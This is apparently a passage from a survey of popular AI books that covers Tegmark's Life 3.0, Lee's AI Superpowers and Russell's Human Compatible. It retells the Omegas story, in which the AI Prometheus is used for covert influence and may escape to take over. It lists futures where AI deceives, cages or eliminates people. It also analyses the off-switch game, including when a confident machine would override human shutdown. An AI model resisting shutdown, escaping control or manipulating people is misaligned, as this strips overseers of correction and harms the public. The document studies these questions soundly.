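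The Omegas spend the money on influence. Front companies sell Prometheus's inventions. Free news channels build trust with good local reporting for about two years, then begin to change viewers' opinions. Candidates selected by Prometheus win elections on seven slogans, including tax cuts, free trade and open borders, and these policies weaken national governments. An alliance of companies takes over schools, health care and welfare, and eventually becomes a world government that the Omegas secretly run.

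In this version of the story, a few idealists keep Prometheus in its box, where it answers questions, and use it to take over the world through disinformation, bribes and coups, while most voters tell pollsters that their lives are improving. The danger here is closer to misuse than to loss of control. Tegmark then considers how Prometheus might escape and take over for itself, which, according to Impett, he thinks would happen sooner or later. Like Bostrom's readers, Tegmark's have to worry about whether anyone could control a superintelligence, but they also have to ask who should control it and whether they would mind being ruled well by people they had never heard of.

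### Twelve futures

The fifth chapter covers the next 10,000 years. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarised its twelve scenarios for the institute's website:

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | People, cyborgs, uploaded minds and superintelligences live in peace because all respect property rights |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI runs society under strict rules, and most people approve |
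| Egalitarian utopia | People, cyborgs and uploaded minds live in peace without property, on a guaranteed income |
| Gatekeeper | An AI prevents anyone from building another superintelligence and otherwise interferes little |
| Protector god | A hidden AI makes people happier while letting them feel in charge |
| Enslaved god | People confine a superintelligence and use its inventions for good or ill |
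| Conquerors | AI gets rid of people as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources |
| Descendants | AIs replace people, who regard them proudly as their children |
| Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI keeps some people, who feel like caged animals |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state bans the research that leads to superintelligence |
| Reversion | People return to a simple life, in the style of the Amish |
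| Self-destruction | People wipe themselves out by other means, such as nuclear war, before they build superintelligence |

Only the conquerors scenario matches the catastrophe that Bostrom feared most. People survive in nine of the twelve scenarios, but this does not mean a 75% chance of survival, because the scenarios are not equally likely. The zookeeper scenario shows that survival might not be worth much. The surveillance state and the return to a simple life show what people might have to give up to avoid superintelligence altogether.

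Tegmark's list of possible futures includes questions that general readers can answer for themselves, such as whether they would want to live under a benevolent dictator. No specialist can tell them that their answer is wrong, whereas most readers would have to defer to specialists on how fast a machine might improve itself. Tegmark wants people to decide what should happen, and considers it a mistake to ask passively what will happen.

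In *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) also asked visitors to the institute's website whether they wanted superintelligence, who should control it, whether an AI helper should be conscious and which of the twelve futures they preferred. The page reports on the first 14,866 people to reply, and the Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) gives the total as over 50,000. Respondents had chosen to visit the site, so their answers cannot be taken to represent public opinion, and some had probably not read the book.

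The list's weakness is that people may not be able to get the future they choose. To get a protector god, someone would have to know how to give a superintelligence the right goals, which is Bostrom's unsolved control problem. An institution would also need the power to carry out the public's choice. The Omegas consult nobody, and nothing in the egalitarian utopia would stop a similar team from starting the same work.

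The list has also circulated without the book's argument. The Blaze's *MIT's AI future scenarios range from Star Trek utopia to human extinction* describes a talk-show host, Pat Gray, reading out several of the scenarios. The article credits MIT with having "identified" twelve possible outcomes, presenting Tegmark's thought experiments as the institution's findings.

### Competence, not malice

Tegmark devotes part of his first chapter to misconceptions about AI. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* discusses the same misconceptions, sometimes in almost the same words. The main myth is that machines will turn evil. "The real worry isn't malevolence, but competence," the page says, because a superintelligence would by definition be very good at achieving its goals, whatever they were. It could harm people without malice, as people who build a hydroelectric dam flood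 an anthill without hating the ants.

The institute uses the example of a heat-seeking missile to answer two related myths, that a machine must be conscious to be dangerous and that it cannot have goals. The missile's path is easiest to explain by saying that its goal is to hit the target, and a pilot trying to escape has no reason to care whether the missile feels anything. The example is a good answer to the complaint that software has no desires, which Quillette's reviewer later made about Bostrom. A superintelligence would not need a robot body either, because with an internet connection it could make money and pay people to do things for it.

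The institute also rejects certainty about dates in either direction. In a poll at its 2015 conference, the median guess for human-level AI was 2045, but some researchers guessed it was hundreds of years away. Newspapers could make this disagreement look like hostility by quoting one sentence at a time. The remark about overpopulation on Mars came from Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher. The institute maintains that Ng cares about safety but prioritizes nearer problems because he expects superintelligence later.

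Tegmark's point about competence holds for machines, but it can distract from the danger of malicious people. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the institute in 2017 that he worried much more about a terrorist programming an AI to kill Americans than about an AI deciding to do so on its own. He was also more worried about job losses than about an AI making that decision. Tegmark does discuss weapons and jobs in a chapter on the near future, and the Omegas' success depends on how people choose to use an obedient machine.

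### Tegmark and Harari

Harari's *Homo Deus* appeared in English a year before *Life 3.0*. Harari describes a new creed, "dataism", which treats living things as algorithms and life as data processing, and he expects it to make human beings unimportant. Bloodworth (2018), writing for the website UnHerd, found the two books' arguments similar in many ways. Meyer, a literary scholar, found that Harari and Tegmark treat what they do not know very differently.

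Meyer reads closely, looking for gaps in knowledge at three levels: what the author does not know; what a whole discipline has not yet settled, such as the nature of consciousness; and what perhaps nobody can know, such as whether there are other universes. He then asks how each author handles these gaps and what sort of reader the author seems to have in mind. His approach draws on a dispute about popular science. The older "deficit model" holds that scientists have knowledge and the public lacks it. More recent scholars describe an exchange in which lawyers, politicians and ordinary citizens also have something to contribute.

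Meyer reads Harari as covering his own gaps with confident analogies, such as likening Elvis Presley to a pharaoh. Harari admits that the details of the future are obscure but writes that "we can nevertheless be sure about the general direction of history". He also tells readers that "people like you and me cannot comprehend" what comes after *Homo sapiens*. Near the end he says that his scenarios are possibilities rather than prophecies, which Meyer calls a lukewarm retraction.

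Tegmark, by contrast, marks his opinions with "I think" and supplies a glossary. He proposes four conditions that any conscious system must meet, including large capacities for storing and processing information, but leaves open whether they are enough. He also gives separate advice to novices, experts and people who like to skip around. Meyer, using terms from the communication scholar Carina Cortassa, calls Harari's approach a "literacy monologue" and Tegmark's an "epistemic dialogue" in which readers can help to decide what happens.

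The quotations support this contrast, but Meyer selected them himself. He did not count how often each author hedges, and no second reader checked his judgements, as one did in the Chilean study of headlines. More importantly, he inferred the reader he describes from the text. He did not ask actual readers whether *Life 3.0* made them feel that the future was open, or whether *Homo Deus* left them resigned. Harari's manner did not stop *Homo Deus* from selling well, and *Der Spiegel* listed it among the five best-selling nonfiction books of 2017.

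Published reactions suggest that readers did not always accept Tegmark's invitation to choose among futures. He writes that if people stop being the smartest beings on the planet, they "might also cede control". Bloodworth quotes this sentence, then describes what future machines *will* do. Publishers Weekly's reviewer summarised *Life 3.0* as forecasting a "robot takeover". Even specialists disagree about the opening story, which Meyer reads as a utopia and Impett as a tale of machine intelligence run amok. A survey experiment with the two books could test Meyer's idea by asking readers how much influence they thought the public had.

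### Sales and reviews

According to the institute's annual report, *Life 3.0* was a *New York Times* and international bestseller and reached Amazon's top ten. The report does not include sales figures. The institute also offered its reader survey in Chinese, French, German, Japanese and Russian, a sign of interest abroad. Barack Obama named *Life 3.0* among his favourite books of 2018, which brought it to the attention of people who do not follow AI. His interest in AI predated the book, since the White House had published a report on the subject during his presidency.

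Reviewers were mostly favourable. Penguin Random House, the publisher, quotes Russell's verdict in *Nature* that the book was "far from the last word" but gave "a fascinating glimpse of the hard thinking required". It also quotes the London *Times*, whose reviewer liked that Tegmark left readers to make up their own minds. Harari praised the book in the *Guardian*, under a headline about how we are ignoring "the AI apocalypse". Kirkus Reviews found *Life 3.0* "expert but often wildly speculative", and Impett complained that it contained more about the Milky Way than about how machine learning works.

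Russell's praise carries less weight because he advised Tegmark's institute. In his *Wall Street Journal* review, *When Machines Run Amok*, Rose wrote that the idea of machines getting out of hand had gained credence in the previous few years, "partly thanks to Mr. Tegmark". The review appeared on the day the book was published, so Rose must have been crediting what Tegmark had done before it.

### The author as organiser

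The Future of Life Institute began in March 2014, four months before *Superintelligence* came out. Its first large event was a conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. The programme, preserved in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), included sessions on jobs, law and whether an intelligence explosion was "science or fiction". The organisers admitted no journalists and did not let participants repeat what others had said without permission. Bostrom and Musk spoke, and Russell and Suleyman sat on the organising committee with Tegmark. Bostrom, Russell, Suleyman and Tegmark, who wrote four of the twelve books, were therefore all at the meeting, and only Bostrom had already written his. Where these four agree, their views should not be counted as independent.

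In *2015*, the institute's review of its year, Conn (2015) wrote that few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference and that essentially all of the 80 or so participants had signed an open letter by the end. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, dates the letter to 11 January. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) gives the text, which calls for research to ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do" and mentions neither superintelligence nor extinction. More than 11,000 people eventually signed, including Etzioni and Goertzel, who both rejected important parts of Bostrom's case. Signing therefore showed support for safety research but indicated very little about the signer's views on superintelligence. Popular Science's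 *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* criticized news headlines for presenting the letter as a warning of doom.

Musk then donated $10 million. Nearly 300 groups applied for grants, and in July 2015 the institute awarded 37 of them a total of about $7 million, some of it from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

In January 2017 the institute brought 146 people to Asilomar, in California, to agree on principles for AI. Staff drew up a list from existing reports and revised it after surveying the guests, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). Small groups then rewrote the list at the conference, sometimes producing rival versions of one principle, and everyone voted. Each of the 23 final principles had the support of at least 90% of participants.

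Tegmark wrote in the annual report that the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), unlike the 2015 letter, had "real teeth" because they explicitly mention superintelligence and existential risk. Nobody could enforce them, however. The last principle is that superintelligence should serve all humanity "rather than one state or organization", a rule the Omegas would have broken from the start. Weld signed the principles, although he was bothered by one against assuming any upper limit on AI's abilities. He thought it implied that superhuman AI was coming very soon and distracted people from more urgent problems.

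### Report or recruitment

Tegmark is open about his connection with the institute. He dedicates the book to its team, "who made everything possible", and calls his epilogue "The Tale of the FLI Team", to match the tale of the Omegas. The institute counts the book among its major accomplishments of 2017. Tegmark (2015) had already written in *Let's Get Prepared!* that the most interesting question about AI was what we do about it, rather than what we think about it. Someone with that view would naturally want readers to join in.

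Impett warns against believing that the AI safety movement "emerged organically among concerned engineers". The institute's own account partly supports this warning, since Conn says that few researchers had been thinking about the subject. Outsiders did much to start the movement, including the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who helped pay for the Puerto Rico meeting. But prominent people in the field joined early. Most of the eleven people on the meeting's scientific organising committee were AI researchers, including the heads of panels or conferences at two professional bodies.

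*Life 3.0* is therefore both a report on this movement and an appeal for members. Tegmark gives readers a real choice among futures but a narrower choice of worries. None of his twelve futures is about biased software, which some readers may consider the most urgent problem. The institute later stopped treating all the options as open. In 2023 it called for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and in September 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 134,000 people have signed the call for a ban.

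## Kai-Fu Lee's AI Superpowers (2018): lost jobs and national rivalry

Kai-Fu Lee is a Taiwanese-American computer scientist who did his doctoral research on speech recognition in the 1980s. He held senior posts at Apple and Microsoft, then ran Google's Chinese business until September 2009, when he founded Sinovation Ventures, which invests in Chinese start-ups. Houghton Mifflin Harcourt published *AI Superpowers* in September 2018.

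Lee was dismissive of the fears of Bostrom and Tegmark. In *The Four Waves of A.I*, an essay adapted from the book, Lee (2018) called superhuman machines a concern "we don't have to face quite yet" and put job losses first. He was blunter in a lecture transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, where he blamed predictions of such machines on "people who want to sell books, people who want to be famous".

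Lee's two main claims are that China would catch up with or overtake the United States in AI and that automation could displace a large share of workers within about 15 years. He based both on the premise that scientists had already made the important discovery and that companies now only had to apply it.

### From discovery to implementation

The discovery was deep learning, in which a program with many layers of simple connected units learns from a huge number of labelled examples. Such a program can learn from millions of past loans to predict who will repay. Lee considered deep learning the only true breakthrough in AI's 60 years and compared it to electricity, which engineers spent decades applying to lighting, cooking and trains.

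Lee thought a country needs brilliant scientists to make discoveries, and he put the American lead over China in top experts at ten to one. But he thought applying a known method takes competent engineers, determined entrepreneurs and data, and that China had more of all three. He estimated that a Chinese company had three to four times as many users as an American one, and three to four times as much data on each user because people in China paid for meals, bicycles and taxes by phone. He multiplied the two estimates to get a tenfold Chinese advantage in data.

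Lee divided the applications into four waves, which overlap in time:

| Wave | Source of data | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Internet AI | Clicks and purchases | Targeted advertising, news feeds |
| Business AI | Records that companies already hold | Loan approval, fraud detection, diagnosis |
| Perception AI | Cameras, microphones and other sensors | Face recognition, smart speakers, shops without cashiers |
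| Autonomous AI | All of the above, in machines that move | Driverless cars, fruit-picking robots |

The first two waves need no robots, which is why Lee expected AI to hit office workers harder than manual workers.

### Sorting the jobs

Lee drew two charts, one for manual jobs and one for office jobs, to show which workers were most at risk. As anayanapalli describes them in *Is Your Job AI-Proof*, both run from asocial work at the bottom to highly social work at the top. For manual jobs, the other axis runs from simple movements in an orderly place to dexterous work in an unpredictable one. For office jobs, it runs from optimising a known quantity to creativity or strategy.

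Each chart has four quarters. Asocial, routine jobs such as dishwashing and basic translation are in the "Danger Zone", and social jobs that need creativity or dexterity are in the "Safe Zone". The "Human Veneer" contains jobs that are social but routine underneath. Lee's essay *The Human Promise of the AI Revolution* gives bartenders and doctors as examples, since a machine could do many of their core tasks while a person dealt with the customer or patient. The last quarter, "Slow Creep", contains asocial jobs that need creativity or dexterity, and machines would take these over gradually.

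### Where the 40 to 50% came from

Lee, in *Estimates of job loss due to automation miss one big factor*, another extract from the book, compares four well-known estimates:

| Estimate | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, Oxford (2013) | 47% | US jobs that could be automated in a decade or two |
| OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries | 9% | US jobs at high risk |
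| PwC, a consultancy | 38% | US jobs at high risk by the early 2030s |
| McKinsey, a consultancy | About 50% | Work tasks worldwide that machines could already do |

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne rated whole occupations, while the OECD's researchers looked at individual workers' tasks, which vary a good deal within an occupation.

Consider an invented office with 100 bookkeepers and 100 salespeople. Software could do 80% of the work of 20 bookkeepers, who only enter invoices. The other 80 also chase late payers and advise managers, so it could do 55% of theirs. It could do 20% of each salesperson's work. An analyst can describe this office in at least three ways:

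| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Count everyone in an occupation that software could mostly do | 100 of 200 jobs, or 50% |
| Count people for whom software could do at least 70% of the work | 20 of 200 jobs, or 10% |
| Add up the hours of work that software could do | 40% of hours |

The first method treats every bookkeeper as the average bookkeeper. The second depends heavily on the cut-off, since lowering it from 70% to 50% would raise the estimate from 10% of jobs to 50%. Two studies that both look at tasks can therefore produce very different estimates, as the OECD's and PwC's did.

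Even specialists mixed up these measures. In *Episode 74* of the podcast Voices in AI, the host told Lee that the 47% was a share of the things people do at work. Frey and Osborne's figure was a share of jobs, though the host was right that they had not predicted how many would disappear.

Lee started from PwC's estimate of 38%, which he took to cover cases where one machine replaces one worker. He then added about 10% for companies that rebuild an industry without the workers. His example was Toutiao, a Chinese news app. No program could do everything a newspaper editor does, but Toutiao's founders did not need one, because an algorithm could choose stories that readers wanted. From the total of 48%, Lee concluded that within 10 to 20 years it would be technically possible to automate 40 to 50% of American jobs.

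Adding the two percentages assumes that no job is in both groups. If the 10% were spread evenly across the workforce, 3.8 points of it would already be in PwC's 38%, and the total would be about 44%. That is still within Lee's range, but the 10% is an experienced investor's guess. In *Review of AI Superpowers*, the economist Preston McAfee, formerly of Yahoo and Microsoft, recommended the book but found it ironic that an author so keen on data made forecasts with "no data whatsoever" behind them.

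Lee expected AI to raise unemployment by 20 to 25 percentage points, or perhaps only 10 to 20. He stressed that he was not predicting 40 to 50% unemployment, because regulation and inertia would slow the job losses and new jobs would offset some of them. Even a 10-point rise would amount to a severe recession.

The reviewer in New York Journal of Books' *AI Superpowers* thought this estimate far too high and said most credible estimates put the rise in unemployment below 8%. The reviewer argued that companies pass on their savings from automation through lower prices or higher wages, people spend the money, and other companies hire workers to meet the demand. In IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis—and Proposes a Solution*, Lee answered that this process takes time. Electricity took over a century to spread, but AI would leave people about one generation to invent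 new jobs and learn them.

McAfee thought both sides should instead have asked whether AI would raise or lower the skill that the remaining work requires, since most technologies replace some work. A bulldozer does the work of many people with shovels but needs a more skilled driver, and wages rise to attract one. McAfee expected AI to be more like the bulldozer because each system was good at only one thing. That was a reasonable view of AI in 2018, but it applies less well to today's general-purpose models.

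### The number on television

James McGregor, a friend of Lee's who read an advance copy, guessed that reviewers would seize on the job figure. In *James McGregor reviews Kai-Fu Lee’s forthcoming book, ‘AI Superpowers’* (2018), he asked readers to notice the words "technical ability".

Lee did not always keep to those words himself. The World Economic Forum (2017) had already reported his belief that machines would take over 50% of jobs within ten years, an extrapolation from Frey and Osborne. On 13 January 2019, the American news programme *60 Minutes* introduced him as "the oracle of AI" (CBS News, *Facial and emotional recognition; how one man is advancing artificial intelligence*). He said there that automation was "going to displace about 40% of jobs in the world" in 15 years (BigDATAwire, 2019), which turned an estimate of what machines could do in the United States into a worldwide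 forecast. When the interviewer, Scott Pelley, pressed him, Lee changed the word to "displaceable" (Fox News, *Will robots take over doctors' jobs*).

The simpler version of Lee's forecast spread more widely. Three days before the interview aired, *Fortune* covered it in *A.I. Expert Says Automation Could Replace 40% of Jobs in 15 Years* (Reisinger, 2019). The South China Morning Post's *A jobless future is coming, says China tech guru Kai-Fu Lee* applied the book's figure of 40 to 50% to jobs "globally". Lee himself had told IEEE Spectrum that about half of the world's jobs were in danger, so journalists did not have to distort his view.

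The host at the Council on Foreign Relations introduced *AI Superpowers* as a bestseller but gave no sales figure. Lee probably reached many more people through television than through the book, and he also had 50 million followers on the Chinese social network Weibo.

### Paying people to care

Lee's remedies came partly from his own illness. He had worked 100 hours a week until doctors diagnosed him with advanced lymphoma, and facing death convinced him that he had neglected the people who loved him. He reasoned that machines could not love anyone, so displaced workers should move into jobs where human warmth matters.

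Lee rejected a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to every citizen. In *What Silicon Valley gets wrong about universal basic income*, he wrote "Absolutely not" of giving everyone $10,000. He thought money alone would not replace the sense of purpose people get from work, and he feared depression, drug abuse and suicide. The book instead proposes a "social investment stipend". As SF Magazine's *A New AI Social Contract* explains, the government would pay a decent salary for care work, community service and education. Heavy taxes on the companies and people who grew rich from AI would fund it.

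Lee also hoped that the market would create caring jobs. He imagined a clinic where AI makes the diagnosis and a caregiver with four years' training listens to the patient and explains the treatment. These caregivers would cost less than doctors, so clinics could hire more of them and give each patient more time. The plan depends on patients continuing to prefer a person to a machine. Some workers who lose their jobs, such as a 55-year-old truck driver, may also not want to become caregivers.

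*AI 2041* (2021), a book of short stories and essays that Lee wrote with the novelist Chen Qiufan, is calmer in tone about work. In Next Big Idea Club's piece on the book, Lee still expects AI to displace more and more jobs over 20 years but is optimistic that new ones will emerge.

### Office jobs by late 2026

The book's forecast can't be judged yet because its deadline is between 2028 and 2038. The ten-year version from 2017 runs until 2027. Lee called that version "uncannily accurate" when *Fortune*'s editor asked about it in March 2024 (Ma, 2024, *Top VC Kai-Fu Lee says his prediction that AI will displace 50%*). That description is wrong if the forecast was about lost jobs, since the American unemployment rate was 4.3% in March 2026 (QOSHE, 2026, *White-collar payrolls have now contracted for 31 straight months*). Lee has a better case if he meant what machines can do, since AI agents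 now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Lee was also right to look at office work. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) describes the work of Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the American labour market. Levanon tracks finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services, which together employ about a fifth of American workers. Employment in these sectors peaked in November 2022 and had fallen 1.9% by early 2026, although their output kept growing, while private employment elsewhere rose 4.1%. Levanon writes in his March slides, *2026 Colloquium on Global Competitiveness* (2026), that AI is "starting to eliminate office jobs" while employers are short of manual workers.

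The sectors gained an average of 569,000 jobs a year between 2010 and 2019, according to Axios. At that rate, they would have gained about 1.7 million jobs in three years. Instead, they lost roughly 600,000, which leaves them about 2.3 million short of the old trend.

That shortfall is measured against a projection, so its size depends on the projection. Much of the 2010s was a recovery from a deep recession, and a trend from those years may have been too steep to last. It is also hard to find out why a company did not hire, because a job it never opened leaves no record of the reason.

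Factors other than AI could explain the decline in office employment. Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026) also lists companies correcting for pandemic over-hiring and streamlining operations. Indeed Hiring Lab's *US Jobs & Hiring Trends Report* (2026) points to uncertainty over tariffs and interest rates and to falling immigration. The timing suggests that AI did not start the decline, because office employment peaked in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, before companies could have reorganised around it. AI may well have kept hiring low since then. Comparing similar companies that adopted AI early and late would test this better than a national trend.

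Even if AI caused the whole shortfall of 2.3 million, that is only about 1.5% of American jobs. Press coverage of the institute's work is also mixed on AI's effect on jobs. Burning Glass Institute's *In the news* lists an *Economist* headline from September 2026 announcing "an AI jobs boom".

Lee's charts are harder to check than his expectation about office work. He put creative work among the safer jobs and told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI "won't invent a new drug" because people have to supply its objectives. The sectors that Levanon tracks employ designers and lawyers as well as data-entry clerks, so their combined job total does not show which kind of job disappeared.

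### Chinese and American models

Lee thought that China could pass the United States in business uses of AI in as few as two years, according to NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the ‘AI superpowers’ war against the US*. A review in Fortune (2018) took the book to mean that China would lead the world in AI within a decade. In late 2026, the strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best models that anyone can download and run are Chinese and some months behind the American ones.

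The premise that the main discoveries were over turned out to be wrong. In *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, a November 2018 review for *Foreign Affairs*, Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding objected that deep learning had advanced through many smaller innovations and was still advancing that way, so American strength in basic research would continue to matter. Google researchers had already published one such innovation in 2017, the design that ChatGPT would later use.

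China's advantage in data also mattered less than Lee expected. Zwetsloot and colleagues pointed out that a data set mostly helps with questions about the same subject. Records of lunch orders in Hangzhou are valuable to a delivery company there but not much use for writing software. ChatGPT learned largely from text, which American companies could collect too. Lee had assumed that data would decide the contest once both countries had enough computing power. From October 2022 the American government restricted sales of advanced chips to China, so Chinese companies could no longer count on having enough computing power.

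Lee's account of Chinese priorities holds up better. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that China's main AI plan focuses on spreading applications through industry and does not mention superintelligence. China's economic planners compare AI to the steam engine and electricity, much as Lee did. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, lists China's advantages as a strong industrial base, plentiful data on particular sectors and "mid-level talent". China could therefore gain a great deal from AI without having the best model.

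### The trouble with a race

Zwetsloot and colleagues admired Lee's chapters on Chinese business and on jobs. They mainly criticized him for exaggerating China's strengths and so encouraging the idea of an arms race, in which one country can gain only if the other loses. They worried that governments that believed this would rush to deploy accident-prone weapons.

Lee told IEEE Spectrum that if the United States delayed driverless trucks to protect drivers' jobs, "the only outcome is that China will catch up". He argued that Chinese companies would collect the data, improve the technology and export it, and American drivers would lose their jobs anyway. Anyone who accepts this argument will find it hard to justify slowing down for any reason, including safety. Lee also had a financial interest in China's success, since his firm invested almost entirely there.

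Lee's last chapter warns against an arms race and compares AI to the early export of steam engines and light bulbs, which benefited both buyers and sellers. He later told Project Syndicate that the book urges readers "to move beyond competitive instincts". Zwetsloot and colleagues thought the last chapter came too late in a book titled *AI Superpowers*. The coverage supports their view, since the *Economist* summarised the book's thesis under a headline that China would prevail.

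But talk of an AI race predated the book. Transformer traces American fears to a Chinese government plan of 2017, and technology companies were citing the race to argue against regulation before *AI Superpowers* came out. Two months after its release, Zwetsloot and colleagues counted more than 50,000 Google results for "AI arms race", compared with fewer than 300 before 2016. Lee's experience working in both countries gave the story authority.

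Frey, whose job estimate Lee had once relied on, disagreed with Lee about China. Frey (2020) recalled in *China Won't Win the Race for AI Dominance* that American experts in 1988 had been just as sure that Japan was about to overtake the United States in computing.

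## Stuart Russell's Human Compatible (2019): wrong objectives as the source of danger

Stuart Russell is a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), which became the field's standard textbook. In 2016 he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group that studies how people can keep control of very capable machines. Viking published *Human Compatible* in October 2019.

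Russell's expertise in AI made him harder for AI researchers to dismiss than Bostrom, a philosopher. His textbook was used in almost 1,500 universities in 135 countries, according to *Progress Report* (Russell, 2020), CHAI's account of its first four years. The report also reprints an endorsement by Judea Pearl, a winner of computing's Turing Award, who wrote that *Human Compatible* had made him a convert and contrasted Russell with "outside alarmists and futurists".

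The psychiatrist Scott Alexander made a similar point in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020). He thought *Human Compatible* mattered partly because its existence proved that top scientists now considered AI safety worth a book. Bostrom's book had filled that role before, but it was older and Bostrom knew less about AI than Russell. Alexander also found Russell's book "bizarrely normal" and could imagine his mother nodding along to it.

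Russell's standing is good evidence that someone can understand AI thoroughly and still fear it. It is weaker evidence that the fear is correct, since several of the people he argued against were also distinguished AI researchers. His work with Tegmark's institute also shows that he did not reach his conclusions in isolation from the other authors.

### The standard model

Philosophers and economists have long held that people act intelligently when their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives. Russell argues that AI researchers applied this definition to machines. An engineer supplies an objective, and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. A route planner minimises travel time, and a chess program maximises its chance of winning. Russell calls this approach the "standard model" of AI and considers it the source of the danger.

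The standard model works well for chess, where the rules define winning exactly. Elsewhere, people cannot list everything they care about, and nothing in the machine's objective protects what they leave out. Russell's favourite illustration is King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then found that he could not eat. In another example, a superintelligent system is told to return carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level, and its solution is to reduce the human population to zero. A weak system with the same objective would do little damage, so the mistake becomes more dangerous as machines improve.

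Russell could point to social media as a real example of machines with the wrong objective, whereas Bostrom had to rely mostly on imaginary ones. The platforms' algorithms choose posts that people are likely to click on. They can get more clicks by learning what each person likes, or by changing people until their clicks are easier to predict. Russell thinks the second method has pushed many users towards extreme views.

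The example shows how a simple objective could cause harm that nobody intended, but it is less clear that this happened. Slate Star Codex cites studies that found YouTube's recommendations did not tend to radicalise viewers, although these studies did not cover earlier versions of the algorithm. Alexander thought that such familiar complaints helped Russell make superintelligence sound ordinary. Readers who already believed that algorithms were doing harm only had to accept that more capable ones would do more harm.

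### Three principles

Russell proposes to replace the standard model with three principles:

1. A machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. It should start out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. It should learn about them from human behaviour.

The principles are guidance for developers, and Russell does not expect anyone to program them in as rules. He defines preferences to include everything a person might care about, however far in the future, and behaviour to include any choice a person makes.

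The third principle draws on inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell pioneered in 1998. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward and the machine learns how to behave. In the inverse version, the machine observes a person's behaviour and infers what reward the person seems to be pursuing. It treats an order as evidence about what someone wants. Alexander imagines telling a robot to make paperclips and then seeing it reach for his dog. When he shouts and lunges for the switch, the robot learns that it has misunderstood the order.

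To learn in this way, the robot needs a "prior", a list of the preferences a person might have and a starting probability for each. Russell imagines someone who values a paperclip at 80 cents at weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. If the robot's list leaves out differences between days, no amount of evidence will teach it this pattern. But if the list includes every conceivable difference, the robot may learn only what this person wanted in her bedroom at 12:08 one January morning. Russell admits there is "no working example" of a system that solves this problem.

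Some critics took Russell to be proposing a single set of values for all machines. In a reply in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he denied that anyone he knew in the field believed in "a single universal set of human 'values'". A machine could learn that two people want different things, but it would still need some way to choose when those wants conflict. Preferences can also change. Russell concedes that the first version of his model assumes stable preferences and so might allow machines to alter what people want, as he complains social media does.

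### Why a machine might leave its off switch alone

"You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," Russell likes to say. This is Bostrom's point that almost any fixed goal gives a machine a reason to prevent its own shutdown. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), Russell and his colleagues used game theory to ask whether making a machine uncertain about its goal would remove this reason.

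In their game, the machine tries to do what is best for one person but does not know exactly what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the machine estimates a 60% chance that its plan is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. Switching off is worth 0.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
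|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a person who blocks only bad plans | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | +6 |

Waiting is best because the person has information the machine lacks. If she presses the switch, the plan must have been bad, and stopping is better by the machine's own standard. The machine therefore has a reason to leave the switch working, even without a separate rule requiring obedience.

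Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person judges perfectly, waiting is never worse than the other two choices. Waiting is strictly better if the machine thinks the plan could be either good or bad, even when it is nearly sure the plan is good. They compare this to the standard result in decision theory that free information cannot make a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

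The result holds only if the person's choice depends on whether the plan is good. If the switch worked at random half the time, waiting would be worth −1, and the machine would do better to switch itself off.

### Where the argument fails

A machine that is certain its plan is good learns nothing by waiting for a person to judge it. If the person judges perfectly, acting and waiting are both worth +10, but any chance that the person will block the plan by mistake makes acting the better choice.

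Real people make mistakes, so the result depends on how sure the machine is and how often the person is wrong. The next table keeps the values of +10 and −20 and assumes the person is as likely to block a good plan as to allow a bad one.

| Machine's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which it stops waiting | What it does instead |
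|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | +6 | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 90% | +7 | +9 | 18% | Acts |
| 99% | +9.7 | +9.9 | 2% | Acts |
| 100% | +10 | +10 | 0% | Acts |

At 60% confidence, the machine defers even to a very poor judge and then shuts itself down, which is harmless. At 99%, it overrides anyone who is wrong more than about one time in fifty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume less harmful errors, made mostly when little is at stake, but they also find that the more confident the machine is, the better a person's judgement must be for it to defer.

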